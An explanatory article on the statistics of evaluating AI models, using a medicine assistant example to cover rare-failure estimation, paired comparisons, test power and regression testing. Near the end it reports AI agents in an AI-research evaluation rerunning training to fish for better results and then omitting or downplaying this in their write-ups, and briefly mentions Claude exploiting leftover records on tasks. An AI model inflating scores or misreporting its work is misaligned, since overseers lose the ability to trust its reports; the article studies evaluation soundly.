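A second comparison can show where the gap comes from. The staff rewrite each logged question in the style of their own test cases, adding the details they would normally include, and run both versions. Suppose the assistant gets 14 questions right only in the tidy version and 5 right only in the user's version. If *b* and *c* are these two counts, then

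difference = (*b* − *c*)/*n* = (14 − 5)/300 = 3 points

SE = √[*b* + *c* − (*b* − *c*)²/*n*]/*n* ≈ 1.4 points

Questions with the same result in both versions add nothing to the difference. About 3 of the 5 points would come from how the staff write and the other 2 from which situations they choose, although the interval for the 3 points is wide, from 0.2 to 5.8. If the wording accounts for most of the difference, the staff can remove the helpful details, but if the choice of situations does, they need to write about less typical patients.

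Some logged questions will have no answer that the experts agree on. Dropping them would bring back the bias that the comparison is meant to find. If 24 of the 300 questions are like this, the company can report two accuracies, one that counts all 24 as wrong and one that counts them all as right. The two will differ by 8 points, which fairly represents the experts' uncertainty.

A company with no users yet can copy Bean and colleagues' method by having members of the public read a scenario and type their own questions. Their participants received £2.25 each, or about £2,900 in all, not including the cost of the doctors' time. These messages would lack the urgency of real ones, but they would leave out details that a pharmacist who already knows the answer would probably include.

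## Ways to estimate rare failure rates without testing everything

It takes 30,000 test cases without a failure to support a claim that the failure rate is below 1 in 10,000, and few companies could afford that many. Some methods can estimate rates this low with far fewer cases. They either test mostly where failures are likely and correct for the oversampling, or measure something more common and extrapolate from it.

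A failure can be rare because few questions trigger it, or because the assistant only occasionally gives a bad answer to a question it usually handles well. The failure rate that users experience depends on both, since it is the average, over their questions, of the chance that the assistant fails on each one. Most methods estimate only one of these rates, either over inputs or over the answers to one fixed input.

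### Testing rare kinds heavily

Suppose people who take two drugs that are dangerous together send 2% of all questions, and the medicine company wants to know how often its assistant fails to warn them. It draws 200 of their questions at random from its logs. If the assistant fails on four of them, the rate over all questions is

share of use × failure rate within the kind = 0.02 × 4/200 = 0.04%

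or 1 in 2,500. The Wilson interval for 4 out of 200 is 0.8% to 5.0%, so if the 2% is exact, the overall rate lies between about 1 in 6,400 and 1 in 1,000. A plain random sample would need about 10,000 questions to be as precise.

Any error in the assumed share carries straight through. If the true share is 4%, the true rate is 0.08%, and no number of extra test cases would reveal the mistake. When the company estimates the share from a random sample of its logs, the two sources of sampling error combine roughly as

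(relative error)² ≈ 1/(failures found) + 1/(questions of this kind in the random sample)

where the relative error is the standard error divided by the estimate. With four failures, and six questions of this kind in a random 300, the relative error is 65%. With 60 such questions in a random 3,000, it falls to 52%. The larger sample is fairly cheap, because the staff only have to sort those questions and don't have to judge any answers.

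The calculation also assumes that the failure happens only in the kind of question tested. This is true by definition for missed drug combinations, but dangerous answers in general can occur in other kinds of question. If the company also tests 100 other questions and finds no dangerous answers, the upper bound on their failure rate is 3%. Those questions make up 98% of use, so they could add up to 2.9 percentage points to the overall rate, over 70 times the estimate of 0.04%. The calculation also leaves out any kind of question that nobody has listed.

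### Importance sampling

Weighting by kind is a simple form of *importance sampling*, which Dorman, Gillman and colleagues (2026), in *Rare Event Analysis of Large Language Models*, apply to language models along with other techniques from statistical physics. The evaluator draws from a distribution *q* in which failures are common, instead of the real distribution *p*, and multiplies each failure by the ratio of its two probabilities:

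estimated rate = (1/*k*) Σ [*p*(*xᵢ*)/*q*(*xᵢ*)] *h*(*xᵢ*)

Here *k* is the number of draws, and *h*(*x*) is 1 for a failure and 0 otherwise. A failure that is 50 times as likely under *q* as under *p* counts as 1/50 of a failure. The estimate is right on average because each *x* is drawn with probability *q*(*x*), which cancels the *q*(*x*) in the ratio. This requires that any failure that can occur under *p* can also occur under *q*.

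With a language model, *x* can be a complete answer and *q* can be an altered version of the model that fails more often. Both versions assign a probability to any given answer, so anyone with full access to them can calculate the ratio of those probabilities exactly.

Meeting the condition isn't enough for a good estimate. Suppose the assistant gives a dangerous answer to one particular question once in 1,000 attempts, usually by missing an interaction and occasionally by naming too high a dose. The company could draw 300 answers from either of two altered versions:

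| | Original | Version A | Weight | Version B | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Misses an interaction | 0.09% | 45% | 0.002 | 0.001% | 90 |
| Names too high a dose | 0.01% | 5% | 0.002 | 50% | 0.0002 |

With version A, about 150 of the 300 answers fail, and the estimate comes to about 0.1%, which is correct. Its relative error is 6%. Plain sampling would need about 300,000 answers to match that precision.

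Version B also fails half the time, but in the wrong way. In 99.7% of tests, none of its 300 answers would miss an interaction. The company would see about 150 dosing errors and estimate a rate of 0.01%, a tenth of the truth, with a 95% interval of about 0.009% to 0.011%. In the other 0.3% of tests, a single missed interaction would add 90/300, or 30 percentage points. These results average out to the right answer, but the variance is 81 times that of plain sampling. The formula shows why:

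Var(estimate) = (1/*k*) [Σ *p*(*x*)²*h*(*x*)/*q*(*x*) − (true rate)²]

The sum becomes enormous if *q* is tiny for a failure that makes up much of the true rate.

One remedy is to draw from a mixture of the original model and altered versions of it. If a tenth of the draws come from the original model, no weight can exceed 10. Dorman and colleagues combine a series of versions, from slightly to strongly altered, so that each overlaps with the next.

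This kind of error also occurs in practice. Reichherzer, Evertz and Holz (2026), in *Amplify, Locate, Estimate (ALE) on Rare-Failure Rates of Fine-Tuned LLMs*, estimated how often a model writes insecure code. In one task, a direct count gave a failure rate of 1.2 in 10,000, but none of the insecure programs it found appeared among the altered model's failures. Importance sampling put the rate at about 1/77 of the direct count, with an interval that excluded anything above 1/50 of the direct count. In another task, a single rare failure accounted for the whole estimate, which was 11 times too high.

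Importance sampling needs far fewer answers when the altered model fails in the same ways as the original. In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) tested five safety-trained open models on 313 harmful requests from a public benchmark. One of them, Llama-3.1-8B, gave a harmful answer to 1.6% of the requests when it answered each once, and at least one harmful answer to 74% of them when it answered each 10,000 times. Importance sampling gave similar estimates of the failure probabilities with 10 to 20 times fewer answers, and 500 answers were enough to estimate probabilities of around 1 in 10,000.

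The comparison left out every request that produced no failures in 10,000 answers, so it can't confirm the lowest estimates. The direct counts also give only rough failure rates. For example, ten failures in 10,000 answers give a Clopper–Pearson interval of 0.05% to 0.18%.

Each of these estimates applies to one exact wording. When Angell and colleagues had another model reword the requests in 25 ways, without trying to trick the target, the chance of a harmful answer often changed by several orders of magnitude. In one case it rose from about 1 in 7 million to 1 in 700. The medicine company could therefore measure the risk for "I'm on warfarin, can I take ibuprofen for my back?" precisely and still know little about the risk when people word the question differently. Angell and colleagues leave estimates for real-world requests to future work.

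Importance sampling over inputs is also difficult because someone has to state the probability of every possible input. *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models* (Wu and Hilton, 2024), which first posed the general problem for language models, used artificial inputs made of randomly chosen pieces of text. Wu and Hilton estimated how often a small model would pick a particular piece of text as the most likely to come next. The true probabilities, which they obtained from about 4.3 billion runs, were between 1 in 100,000 and 1 in a billion. With only 65,536 runs, importance sampling gave better estimates than their other methods.

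But this method returns zero if its search never finds an input that triggers the event. Wu and Hilton give the example of a model that outputs a cryptographic hash, a scrambled code computed from its input. Nobody could find an input that produces a chosen code, although the probability of that code is easy to work out. The medicine company has a more basic problem, because nobody knows the probability that a patient will type a given sentence. The company can estimate what share of questions falls into each broad kind, so weighting by kind is more practical.

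### Splitting a rare event into steps

*Splitting* methods write the probability of a rare event as a product of larger ones:

P(failure) = P(step 1) × P(step 2, given step 1) × … × P(failure, given the last step)

An event with a probability of 1 in 100,000 could consist of five steps, each with a probability of 1 in 10 once the previous step has happened. In *adaptive multilevel splitting*, the evaluator starts with, say, 1,000 random examples and scores each by how close it is to the event. The evaluator keeps the best tenth, copies them to get back to 1,000, and randomly changes the copies without letting any score fall below the last cut-off. After enough rounds, some examples reach the event, and the product of the shares kept in each round is the estimate of its probability.

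If the copies become fully independent of one another, five rounds give a relative error of

√(5 × 0.9/(1,000 × 0.1)) ≈ 21%

Plain sampling would need about 2.2 million examples for that. In practice, making the copies independent takes many extra changes to each one. The method also needs a score, not just a right-or-wrong mark, to show which safe answers came close to failing.

*Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (Parulekar and Liu, July 2026) applied splitting to Wu and Hilton's test problem. It split on the model's internal activations, the numbers the model computes while processing text, because, unlike words, these can change in small steps. The score was how far the chosen piece of text was ahead of or behind the strongest alternative. If overestimates and underestimates count equally, the method did better than every earlier one on one-layer and four-layer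 models, and about as well as the best of them on a two-layer model.

An older method by Wu and Hilton did better when underestimates were penalized much more heavily, because it tends to overestimate. A safety team may prefer that bias, but a team that has to investigate every alarm may not. Parulekar and Liu also warn that some activations their method finds may not correspond to any possible text, and they call their estimates diagnostic evidence rather than certified bounds. The tests used tiny models and inputs that weren't natural sentences, and the "true" probability of the rarest events was based on only about four occurrences.

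*Weighted-ensemble* sampling splits the answer instead of the input. *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models* (Liu, Didier and colleagues, October 2026) adapted the method from molecular simulations. The model starts many answers to the same prompt and pauses at intervals. At each pause, the evaluator sorts the unfinished answers into groups whose members seem about equally likely to end in failure, then copies some answers and drops others until the groups are about the same size. The evaluator divides each group's total weight equally among its members.

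Suppose an evaluator has 100 unfinished answers with a weight of 0.01 each, and two of them look risky. The evaluator copies the risky answers until there are 50, with a weight of 0.0004 each, and drops all but 50 of the safe-looking ones, which then have a weight of 0.0196 each. If five of the risky answers end in failure and none of the others do, the estimated failure rate is 5 × 0.0004 = 0.2%. The estimate is right on average however the evaluator forms the groups, because the original model writes all the text and each group keeps its total weight.

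The grouping affects precision. Liu and colleagues tested a small story-writing model on a prompt that led to a toxic story about 12 times in a million. The best grouping, which used the model's internal activations early in the story, matched the precision of plain sampling with 2.16 times as many samples. Grouping answers only by how toxic the text was so far did worse than plain sampling (0.38 times), and random groups did worse still (0.18 times). Even with the best grouping, estimates from separate runs had a standard deviation of 20 in a million, larger than the rate itself, so a single run would give little information about the rate.

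The method can still give accurate estimates from old samples when the definition of a failure changes. Liu and colleagues tested several methods using a strict definition of toxicity, then widened it, which raised the true rate more than sixfold. When they reused the saved samples, the best weighted-ensemble estimates were within about 2% of the new rate, while two methods that draw from an altered distribution underestimated it by about 60%. If the medicine company later decided that an outdated dose also counts as dangerous, it could reuse its old samples. But as with Angell and colleagues' estimates, each result is a rate for one prompt.

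### Forecasting the worst question

To get from single questions to a whole population, Jones and colleagues estimate the failure probability *p* of each question in a sample and extrapolate the highest values. They convert each probability to a score,

ψ = −log(−log *p*)

and use a result from *extreme value theory*, the statistics of maximums. Under fairly general conditions, the share *S* of questions with a score above ψ follows a straight line on a logarithmic scale once ψ is high enough:

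log *S*(ψ) = *a*ψ + *b*

They fit *a* and *b* to the ten highest scores. The worst of *n* questions should be roughly the one that only 1/*n* of questions exceed, so setting *S* = 1/*n* gives

ψ(*n*) = −(log *n* + *b*)/*a*, and *p*(*n*) = exp(−exp(−ψ(*n*)))

In practice, each tenfold increase in the number of questions multiplies −log *p* by the same factor. Suppose the company measures 1,000 questions, and the assistant fails on the worst with probability 1 in 100,000 and on the tenth worst with probability 1 in a million. The factor is then 11.5/13.8 = 0.83, which gives the following forecast.

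| Number of questions | Failure probability of the worst one | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1 in 1,000,000 | measured |
| 1,000 | 1 in 100,000 | measured |
| 10,000 | about 1 in 15,000 | forecast |
| 100,000 | about 1 in 3,000 | forecast |

Jones and colleagues tested the method on model-written requests for dangerous information. They used samples of 100 to 1,000 requests to forecast the worst result among 10,000 to 90,000, for two versions of Anthropic's Claude and their base models. The forecasts were within a factor of ten of the actual value 72% of the time. The average error was 1.7 orders of magnitude, or a factor of about 50, so some of the misses must have been very large. A simpler method, which fitted a bell curve to all the scores, had an average error of 2.4 orders of magnitude. Its forecasts were too low 72% of the time, compared with 34% for the method Jones and colleagues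 tested.

They also forecast the chance of at least one harmful answer among up to 500,000 requests,

1 − Π(1 − *pᵢ*)

Estimates based on 1,000 requests were off by an average of 1.3 orders of magnitude, or a factor of about 20. The chance of getting at least one harmful answer across many requests could be high even when no single request was likely to produce one.

Most of these tests measured the probability of one fixed sentence, because measuring the chance of any harmful answer takes many runs per request. In a smaller test that used repeated runs, 75% of the forecasts were right about whether the worst request would succeed more than half the time. Importance sampling could make such measurements with less computation. Angell and colleagues used it on 7,725 reworded requests, and the probabilities for 30% of them accurately predicted how bad the worst of the rest would be.

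In both studies, the sample came from the same source as the requests being forecast. If the company's 1,000 questions are all about adults, the forecast for 100,000 applies only to questions about adults. A single unusual question can also change the forecast considerably, because only ten points determine the line.

### Extrapolating from a version that fails more often

Developers often *fine-tune* a model (train it further) to make a failure rarer, but they may not be able to tell whether it worked. In Reichherzer and colleagues' main example, a model has to compare two secret codes without letting the time it takes reveal anything about them. A test of 2,000 answers usually found no failures before or after fine-tuning. It took a few hundred thousand answers in total to show that the failure had become rarer.

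Their method, which they published in October 2026, uses the model before and after fine-tuning to define a series of versions that fail more and more often. A number α gives the position in the series: −1 is the fine-tuned model, 0 the model before fine-tuning, and higher values are versions that fail more. An automatic scan, which needs nobody to judge answers, picks a position α\* where failures are common but not close to universal. The evaluator then judges 1,024 answers from that version and extrapolates in a straight line:

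log *P*(α) ≈ log *P*(α\*) + (α − α\*) × *s*

where *P* is the failure rate and *s* the slope. The slope comes from the same 1,024 answers, because it equals the average rate at which the log-probability of each failed answer changes with α.

In the main example, 124 of the 1,024 answers (12.1%) at α\* = 4.5 failed. The fine-tuned model is 5.5 steps away. With a slope of 1.5, its failure rate would be about 3 in 100,000, but with a slope of 1.3 it would be three times as high. A small error in the slope or a slight bend in the line therefore has a large effect on the estimate.

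Even so, 37 of 41 estimates were within a factor of three of direct counts, at rates down to a few in 100,000. The two worst estimates on a public code benchmark were about eight times too low and five times too high. This method was much more accurate than importance sampling when the altered model failed in different ways from the real one, but importance sampling was usually better when the failures matched. An evaluator can calculate both estimates from the same answers, and a large gap between them is a warning sign.

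The medicine company could use this method only if it had the probabilities from both versions of its model. Companies that rent a model from a large developer usually don't have these. Reichherzer and colleagues tested only one model, Qwen3-8B, on fixed prompts that called for short pieces of code.

### Random samples of real use

None of these methods can reveal failures on kinds of questions that its source never produces. A random sample of real use includes those questions in their true proportions and in the users' own words, even if nobody has thought of them. It also doesn't require an altered model or assumptions about the shape of a distribution's tail.

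Judging the answers takes the most effort. If an expert needs two minutes for each, 30,000 answers take 1,000 hours. If the experts wrongly mark one safe answer in 1,000 as dangerous, a sample of that size with three dangerous answers would produce about 30 false alarms, so someone has to recheck every answer marked dangerous.

The company can reduce the work by using a program to flag risky answers. Suppose it flags 600 of 30,000, and the experts read all 600 plus a random 400 of the rest. If they find 12 dangerous answers among the 600 and none among the 400, the estimated rate is 12/30,000, or 0.04%. But each of the 400 represents 73.5 unflagged answers, so a single dangerous one among them would raise the estimate about sevenfold. Even with none, the upper bound on dangerous answers that the program missed is about 0.7% of all answers. As in version B of the importance-sampling example,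 failures that the program misses are rare in the sample but have very large weights.

Privacy is a particular problem for a medicine assistant because people tell it about pregnancies, addictions and psychiatric drugs. Removing names may not be enough, since a rare illness and the name of a small town can together identify someone. The company may need users' consent, and it should limit who can read the sample. If people with embarrassing questions refuse consent more often than others, the sample will no longer be random and will underrepresent those questions.

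The assistant also has to be in use before the company can sample users' questions. If it gives a dangerous answer to one question in 10,000, users will on average have received three dangerous answers by the time the company has collected 30,000 questions. Jones and colleagues suggest taking questions from a small trial before the full release, or from past use. The company can test a new version on old questions before anyone relies on it, but in longer conversations the users' later messages responded to the old version's answers.

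Past questions can also stop being typical of what people ask. Jones and colleagues point out that people who want to misuse a model adapt to it, and that others find new uses as models improve. Last year's logs contain no questions about a drug that came out this month. If the assistant gets better at reading photographs, more people may send it pictures of their pills.

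## Claims that a small set does support

"97% reliable" is a claim about a rate in use, which 300 written cases can't support by themselves. The medicine company can use the same cases to support other useful claims, some of which need only one case.

### One failure refutes "never"

If a company advertises that its assistant never misses a dangerous drug combination, one missed combination disproves the claim, whether testers tried 300 cases or only that one. The test message must be one a patient could send, but it doesn't have to be a likely one.

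The failure gives much less information about frequency. If the 300 cases were drawn at random from real use, one dangerous answer would be evidence against a claimed rate of 1 in 10,000, because at that rate 300 cases would rarely include one. But if a pharmacist wrote the case to trip the assistant up, the answer shows only that the failure is possible.

The company could reply that the answer was right and the marking was wrong. Even careful teams make marking errors. *Demystifying evals for AI agents*, Anthropic's January 2026 guide for developers, reports that Anthropic's model Opus 4.5 first scored 42% on CORE-Bench, a test of reproducing scientific results. A researcher then found that the marking rejected "96.12" where the key had "96.124991…", that some tasks were ambiguous, and that others had random results nobody could reproduce exactly. After the team fixed these faults and gave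 the model less restrictive software, the score rose to 95%. According to the guide, when a leading model fails a task on all of many attempts, the task is usually broken.

The objection that some labels may be wrong is easy to answer for an existence claim, because only one case has to be checked. Two pharmacists can read the question and the reply without seeing each other's verdict. If both call the reply dangerous, the claim that the model never gives a dangerous reply is false, however many of the other 299 labels are wrong.

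The company could also blame the test format. Some models that underestimated the urgency of an asthma case when they had to answer with a single letter gave the right advice in free text. The single-letter failure is real, but it refutes only a claim that covers that format. The tester should therefore repeat the case in the product as patients see it, and publish the exact message, the version and the number of attempts. Even one dangerous reply in 100 attempts refutes a claim that the product never gives one.

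A single success shows that a model can do something only if the tester has ruled out luck, a memorised answer and cheating. For example, Anthropic found that Claude gained an unfair advantage on some internal tasks by reading the record of changes left over from earlier attempts.

### Changing one thing in a case

Suppose the staff suspect that the assistant answers less carefully when a user mentions a friend who had no problems. They send the warfarin question 20 times as written and 20 times with the sentence "My friend takes both and she's fine" added. The assistant warns of bleeding 19 times without the sentence and 11 times with it. If the sentence had no effect, a difference at least this large would occur 0.8% of the time, according to Fisher's exact test, a standard way to compare two small groups.

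In the earlier notation, *xᵢ* is the chance that the assistant gets case *i* right. The effect of the sentence on that case is

τᵢ = *xᵢ*(with the sentence) − *xᵢ*(without it)

and the estimate here is −40 percentage points. It doesn't matter whether the warfarin question is typical of anything, because both groups of runs use the same question. Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, points out that researchers rarely get such clean repeats elsewhere. People can't completely forget what they thought the first time, and doctors can't undo a treatment to try again. A language model can start afresh on every run.

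The result depends on changing only one thing. The extra sentence also makes the message longer, so the staff should try a neutral one of similar length, such as "My friend is visiting this week." The correct answer must be the same for both versions. The staff should alternate between the two versions in case the developer updates the model halfway through.

Generalizing the result takes more situations. Suppose the staff repeat the experiment on 30 situations, with so many runs of each that luck in the answers hardly matters, and the average effect is −8 points. If the effects have a standard deviation of 20 points across situations, then

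SE = 20/√30 ≈ 3.7 points

and the 95% interval runs from about −15 to −1. More runs would not narrow it. If the staff drew the 30 situations at random from a wider set, the interval applies to that set. If they picked the 30 by hand, the average is sound for those 30, and extending it to users' questions takes an argument that the effect is similar there. The finding that misleading remarks shifted ChatGPT Health's triage advice has the same standing.

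A null result needs more careful interpretation. If the assistant gets a question right every time in both versions, the question may be too easy for the sentence to matter.

### Comparing two models on the same cases

Suppose the company considers replacing its assistant with a cheaper one and runs both on the 300 cases. The current assistant gets 291 right and the cheaper one gets 282. Only one of the two is right on 21 cases, the current assistant on 15 and the cheaper one on 6.

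The other 279 cases contain no evidence about which is better. If the two were equally good, each of the 21 disagreements would be equally likely to go either way, like the toss of a coin. The exact version of *McNemar's test* calculates how often 21 tosses would split at least as unevenly as 15 to 6:

*p* = 2 × [C(21, 0) + C(21, 1) + … + C(21, 6)] / 2²¹ = 2 × 82,160/2,097,152 ≈ 0.078

where C(21, *k*) is the number of ways to choose *k* of the 21 cases. The result is above the usual threshold of 0.05, so the company can't rule out luck. It would be wrong to conclude that the two assistants are equally good, though, since the best estimate is still that the current one is 3 points better.

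A single wrong label among the six cases could change this verdict, since a split of 16 to 5 would give *p* = 0.027. The approximate version of the test, which divides the squared difference by the number of disagreements, gives 9²/21 = 3.86. This is just above its threshold of 3.84, so a company that used it would report a significant difference. The exact test is stricter. With 21 disagreements, it gives a false alarm in only 2.7% of comparisons between equal models, rather than the nominal 5%.

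The two scores alone can't settle the matter, because they are compatible with very different splits:

| Only the current assistant right | Only the cheaper one right | Exact *p* |
|---|---|---|
| 9 | 0 | 0.004 |
| 15 | 6 | 0.078 |
| 18 | 9 | 0.12 |

In every row the scores are 291 and 282. In the first row, the cheaper assistant fails every case the current one fails, plus nine others, which is strong evidence that it is worse. If a company publishes only total scores, readers can't tell these situations apart.

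The same point in terms of variance is that

Var(A − B) = Var(A) + Var(B) − 2 Cov(A, B)

The last term is the shared difficulty that cancels when both models answer the same cases. In the medicine example, the two assistants share only three failures, so pairing reduces the standard error of the difference only slightly, from 1.7 points to 1.5.

Comparing two models question by question, called pairing, and averaging over repeated runs can let a small test set detect much smaller differences. Wang calculates the effect for HumanEval, a set of 164 programming problems, and models that solve about half of them. Without pairing, two models must differ by 11 points for the difference to be significant. Pairing lowers this to 8 points, and pairing combined with averaging over many runs lowers it to between 2 and 4. Across more than 100,000 pairs of models, Wang found that randomness in the answers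 usually contributed more noise than the choice of questions did. Repeated runs can remove the noise that comes from the answers.

### How small a difference a set can detect

A comparison with too few cases can miss a real difference. A test's *power* is its chance of detecting a difference that exists, and researchers commonly ask for at least 80%. Card, Henderson and colleagues (2020) applied this argument to language research in *With Little Power Comes Great Responsibility*, which examined GLUE, then a popular collection of language tests. One of those tests, WNLI, has 147 items. Card and colleagues estimated that a new model would have to beat the best existing one by 5.3 points for WNLI to detect the improvement reliably. The improvements that researchers claimed on WNLI averaged 1.7 points.

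For a paired comparison on *n* cases, the smallest difference that a test detects 80% of the time is roughly

δ ≈ (1.96 + 0.84) × √(*d*/*n*)

where *d* is the share of cases on which the two models disagree. It was 7% in the medicine example. Models with middling scores disagree more often.

| Number of cases | Models disagree on 7% of cases | Models disagree on 20% of cases |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | none | about 12 points |
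| 300 | about 4 points | about 7 points |
| 1,000 | about 2 points | about 4 points |

The exact test needs slightly larger differences than these. The first row has "none" because two models that disagree on 7% of cases can't differ by more than 7 points. Even if the better model were right in every disagreement, a set of 100 cases would detect the difference only 71% of the time.

With 300 cases, the company's comparison had about a 50% chance of detecting a true difference of 3 points. With about 600 cases, it would have had an 80% chance. Miller gets a larger number, 969 questions for a 3-point difference, in an example where scores are spread evenly between 0 and 1. He uses a variance of 1/9 for the differences, but his stated assumptions imply 1/12, which lowers the number to about 730.

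Low power also distorts the differences that reach significance. With 21 disagreements, the smallest significant split is 16 to 5, a difference of 3.7 points. If the true difference were 1 point, any significant result would exaggerate it by a factor of about 3.7 or more. Card and colleagues warn of this exaggeration and of significant results that point in the wrong direction.

### Whether very small subsets preserve rankings

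Running a large benchmark costs money, so researchers have looked for small subsets, sometimes of only ten items, that rank models in the same order as the full benchmark. In *How Reliable is Language Model Micro-Benchmarking?*, Yauney, Warraich and Swayamdipta (2025) tested several ways of choosing such subsets, using published results for hundreds of models. For each subset size, they looked at how far apart two models' scores on the full benchmark had to be for the subset to rank the better model first at least 80% of the time.

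Ten questions were often too few to rank models consistently. On MMLU-Pro, a broad multiple-choice test with about 12,000 questions, no method could use ten questions to consistently rank models less than 3.5 points apart. On the older MMLU, ten random questions could consistently rank only models at least 20 points apart. Among 32 models of similar size, 51% of pairs scored within 5 points of each other on MMLU-Pro, too close for subsets of 25 questions to rank consistently.

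A high overall correlation between rankings can hide this problem, because most pairs in a varied collection of models are far apart and easy to order. A buyer usually wants to compare the few models that are close. The best model tends to keep its place because it is well ahead of most others.

With about 250 items, the subsets could rank models 2 points apart, and choosing items at random worked about as well as the clever methods. In the table above, even 300 cases can't detect a difference of less than 4 points, because the table uses a stricter standard. Yauney and colleagues required only that the better model come out ahead four times in five. A significance test also requires a margin that is unlikely to be luck, which takes a difference more than three times as big. If the medicine company has to choose one assistant now, and they cost the same, it should take the one that is ahead.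 If it wants to tell the public that one is better, it needs the stricter standard.

More recent studies are more favourable to small sets, but they mostly use larger ones. *Knowledge Index of Noah's Ark* (2026) presents a benchmark of 899 items. The top model stayed first in 94% of random halves, although gaps under about 2 points were too small to resolve. Some of that agreement is automatic, because each half is part of the full set it is compared with. *You Don't Need to Run Every Eval* (2026) skips some tests and predicts their scores from a model's other results. For models at least five points apart, the predictions ranked them correctly 92.1% of the time.

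Ndzomga (2026), in *Efficient Benchmarking of AI Agents*, studied eight benchmarks for agents, whose results depend on the surrounding software as well as on the model. He kept only tasks that between 30% and 70% of earlier agents had solved, since a task that nearly every agent passes, or nearly every agent fails, does little to show which agents are better. This filter cut the number of tasks by 44% to 70% and largely preserved the rankings. With the best selection method for each kind of test, about 90% of pairs of agents were in the right order, even when the agents used unfamiliar software. Predictions of the actual scores were much less accurate, and on one benchmark they were worse than guessing the average.

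Hardt found a similar contrast between rankings and scores in image recognition. The medicine company therefore can't use one set equally well to compare assistants and to estimate their accuracy. Most of its 300 cases are too easy to help it choose between two good assistants. If it replaced them with cases that assistants get right about half the time, it could compare assistants more precisely, but the score would no longer resemble accuracy on users' questions. The method also requires enough tasks of middling difficulty. One of Ndzomga's benchmarks, SciCode, had only four, and he left it out of the main results.

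### Checking that a new version hasn't broken anything

After changing its assistant's instructions, a company can rerun a fixed list of cases that used to work and check whether they still do. Engineers call this a *regression test*. The claim is only about the cases on the list, so the company doesn't have to show that they represent its users.

Anthropic advises teams that build agents to start with 20 to 50 simple test tasks drawn from real failures, such as those in bug trackers or customer support complaints, rather than wait until they have hundreds. Its reason is that changes early in development often have large effects, which a small set can detect. For example, if a new version fixes 10 of 30 tasks and breaks one, McNemar's test gives *p* = 0.012. Later changes tend to be smaller, and 30 tasks are too few to measure them because each task accounts for 3.3 percentage points of the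 score.

The guide distinguishes tests of what an agent can't yet do well, which should start with a low pass rate, from regression tests, which should stay close to 100%. Tasks move from the first group to the second as the agent masters them. The guide also recommends testing both when a behaviour should occur and when it shouldn't. Anthropic's tests for web search included questions that Claude should look up and others it should answer from memory. If the medicine company's cases all called for a referral to a pharmacist, an assistant could pass by referring everyone, including people who ask whether they can take a tablet with juice.

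Randomness causes false alarms in regression testing. If an assistant passes each of 50 regression cases 99% of the time, it has a 39% chance of failing at least one of them on a given run, even when nothing has changed. The staff should therefore repeat a failed case several times before they conclude that the new version caused the failure. They also need to repeat cases that passed, because a single run will miss a drop in a case's success rate from 100% to 50% half the time.

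A clean result means that the new version still handles the listed cases. The new version could have broken something that isn't on the list, and the company should add any such failure to the list when it finds one.

### Why tuning on the set spoils the score

Staff who use the 300 cases to improve the assistant can't then use the score on those cases to estimate its accuracy. Suppose they try 20 versions of its instructions, all with a true accuracy of 94%. Scores on 300 cases vary by about 1.4 points through luck. The best of the 20 would score about 96.5% on average if their scores were independent. Because all 20 versions face the same questions, their scores are partly correlated, but even with a correlation of 0.5 the best would average nearly 96%. The staff would pick that version and report an improvement of almost two points, although its true accuracy is still 94%.

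Repairing the nine failures one by one has a stronger effect. Adding "warfarin and ibuprofen can cause bleeding" to the instructions fixes one combination, while adding "check every pair of drugs the user mentions" might fix hundreds. Either kind of repair can bring the score to 100%, so the score can't show which kind the staff made.

An ordinary confidence interval doesn't account for choosing among versions, because it treats the chosen version as the only one tried. The usual remedy is to set aside some cases, say 100 of the 300, and run them only once, on the final version. The estimate is then less precise because it rests on fewer cases. If the staff read the failures on those 100 cases and make further changes, they need new cases for the next estimate.

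None of this makes the set less useful as a regression test, because the staff are supposed to know what is in it and fix whatever fails.

### A test with one task

Some of the most expensive tests have only one task. In October 2026 the research group Epoch AI published early results from InnovationEval, which tests whether AI can discover new methods for AI research. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes the task, in which an agent had to invent a technique for *post-training*, the later stage of training in which developers refine a model's behaviour. The agent's technique was compared with Self-Distillation Policy Optimization (SDPO), a recent technique by human researchers in which a model learns from its own mistakes.

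Epoch gave Anthropic's Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol each 3,000 hours of processor time and no internet access. Neither model had seen the SDPO paper. Sol achieved 35% of SDPO's improvement on a generous reading, and 15% after Epoch allowed for slower training and excluded gains from outside the task's rules. Even that 15% seemed to come from methods Sol already knew. Fable 5's technique brought no improvement.

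Both agents had also repeated nearly identical training runs and kept the best results, the same trick as picking the luckiest of 20 versions. Their working notes show that they knew this would inflate their scores. Fable 5 described its reruns as "purely to fish for better checkpoints" (saved copies of the model). In its write-up, Fable 5 mentioned the reruns only in passing, and Sol left its own out entirely.

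The last finding, that leading agents can knowingly inflate research results and write them up misleadingly, is a strong existence claim, and one task is enough to prove it. The test also refutes any claim that these two agents could match every invention they are asked to rediscover.

The SDPO result gives almost no information about how often agents would succeed at such tasks. If SDPO were a random draw from recent innovations, one failure in one attempt would put the upper 95% confidence bound on an agent's success rate at 95%. The result also doesn't show how the agents compare with people. SDPO worked well enough to publish, and a human team with the same brief and computing budget might also have failed. Owen and Bye conclude that AI is "far from automating AI R&D". Their result is consistent with that, but a claim about all AI research needs evidence from many more tasks. They plan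 to repeat the method on others.

Newer models did better, but the task no longer measured the same thing. GPT-6 Astra got the highest score by partially reconstructing SDPO, which was evidently in its training data. It still fell short of the original, as did Fable 5 when Epoch gave it the paper. Fable 5's result is more informative about the cause, because adding the paper was the only change. On this task at least, Fable 5 had trouble carrying out an idea it was given, so a lack of ideas wasn't its only problem.

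*AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research* draws on two case studies, which its subtitle calls "early evidence". Two failures in two attempts would still be consistent with a success rate of up to 78%. But someone who reads everything an agent did over several days can see where it went wrong, and can then write quicker tests to find out how common that mistake is.
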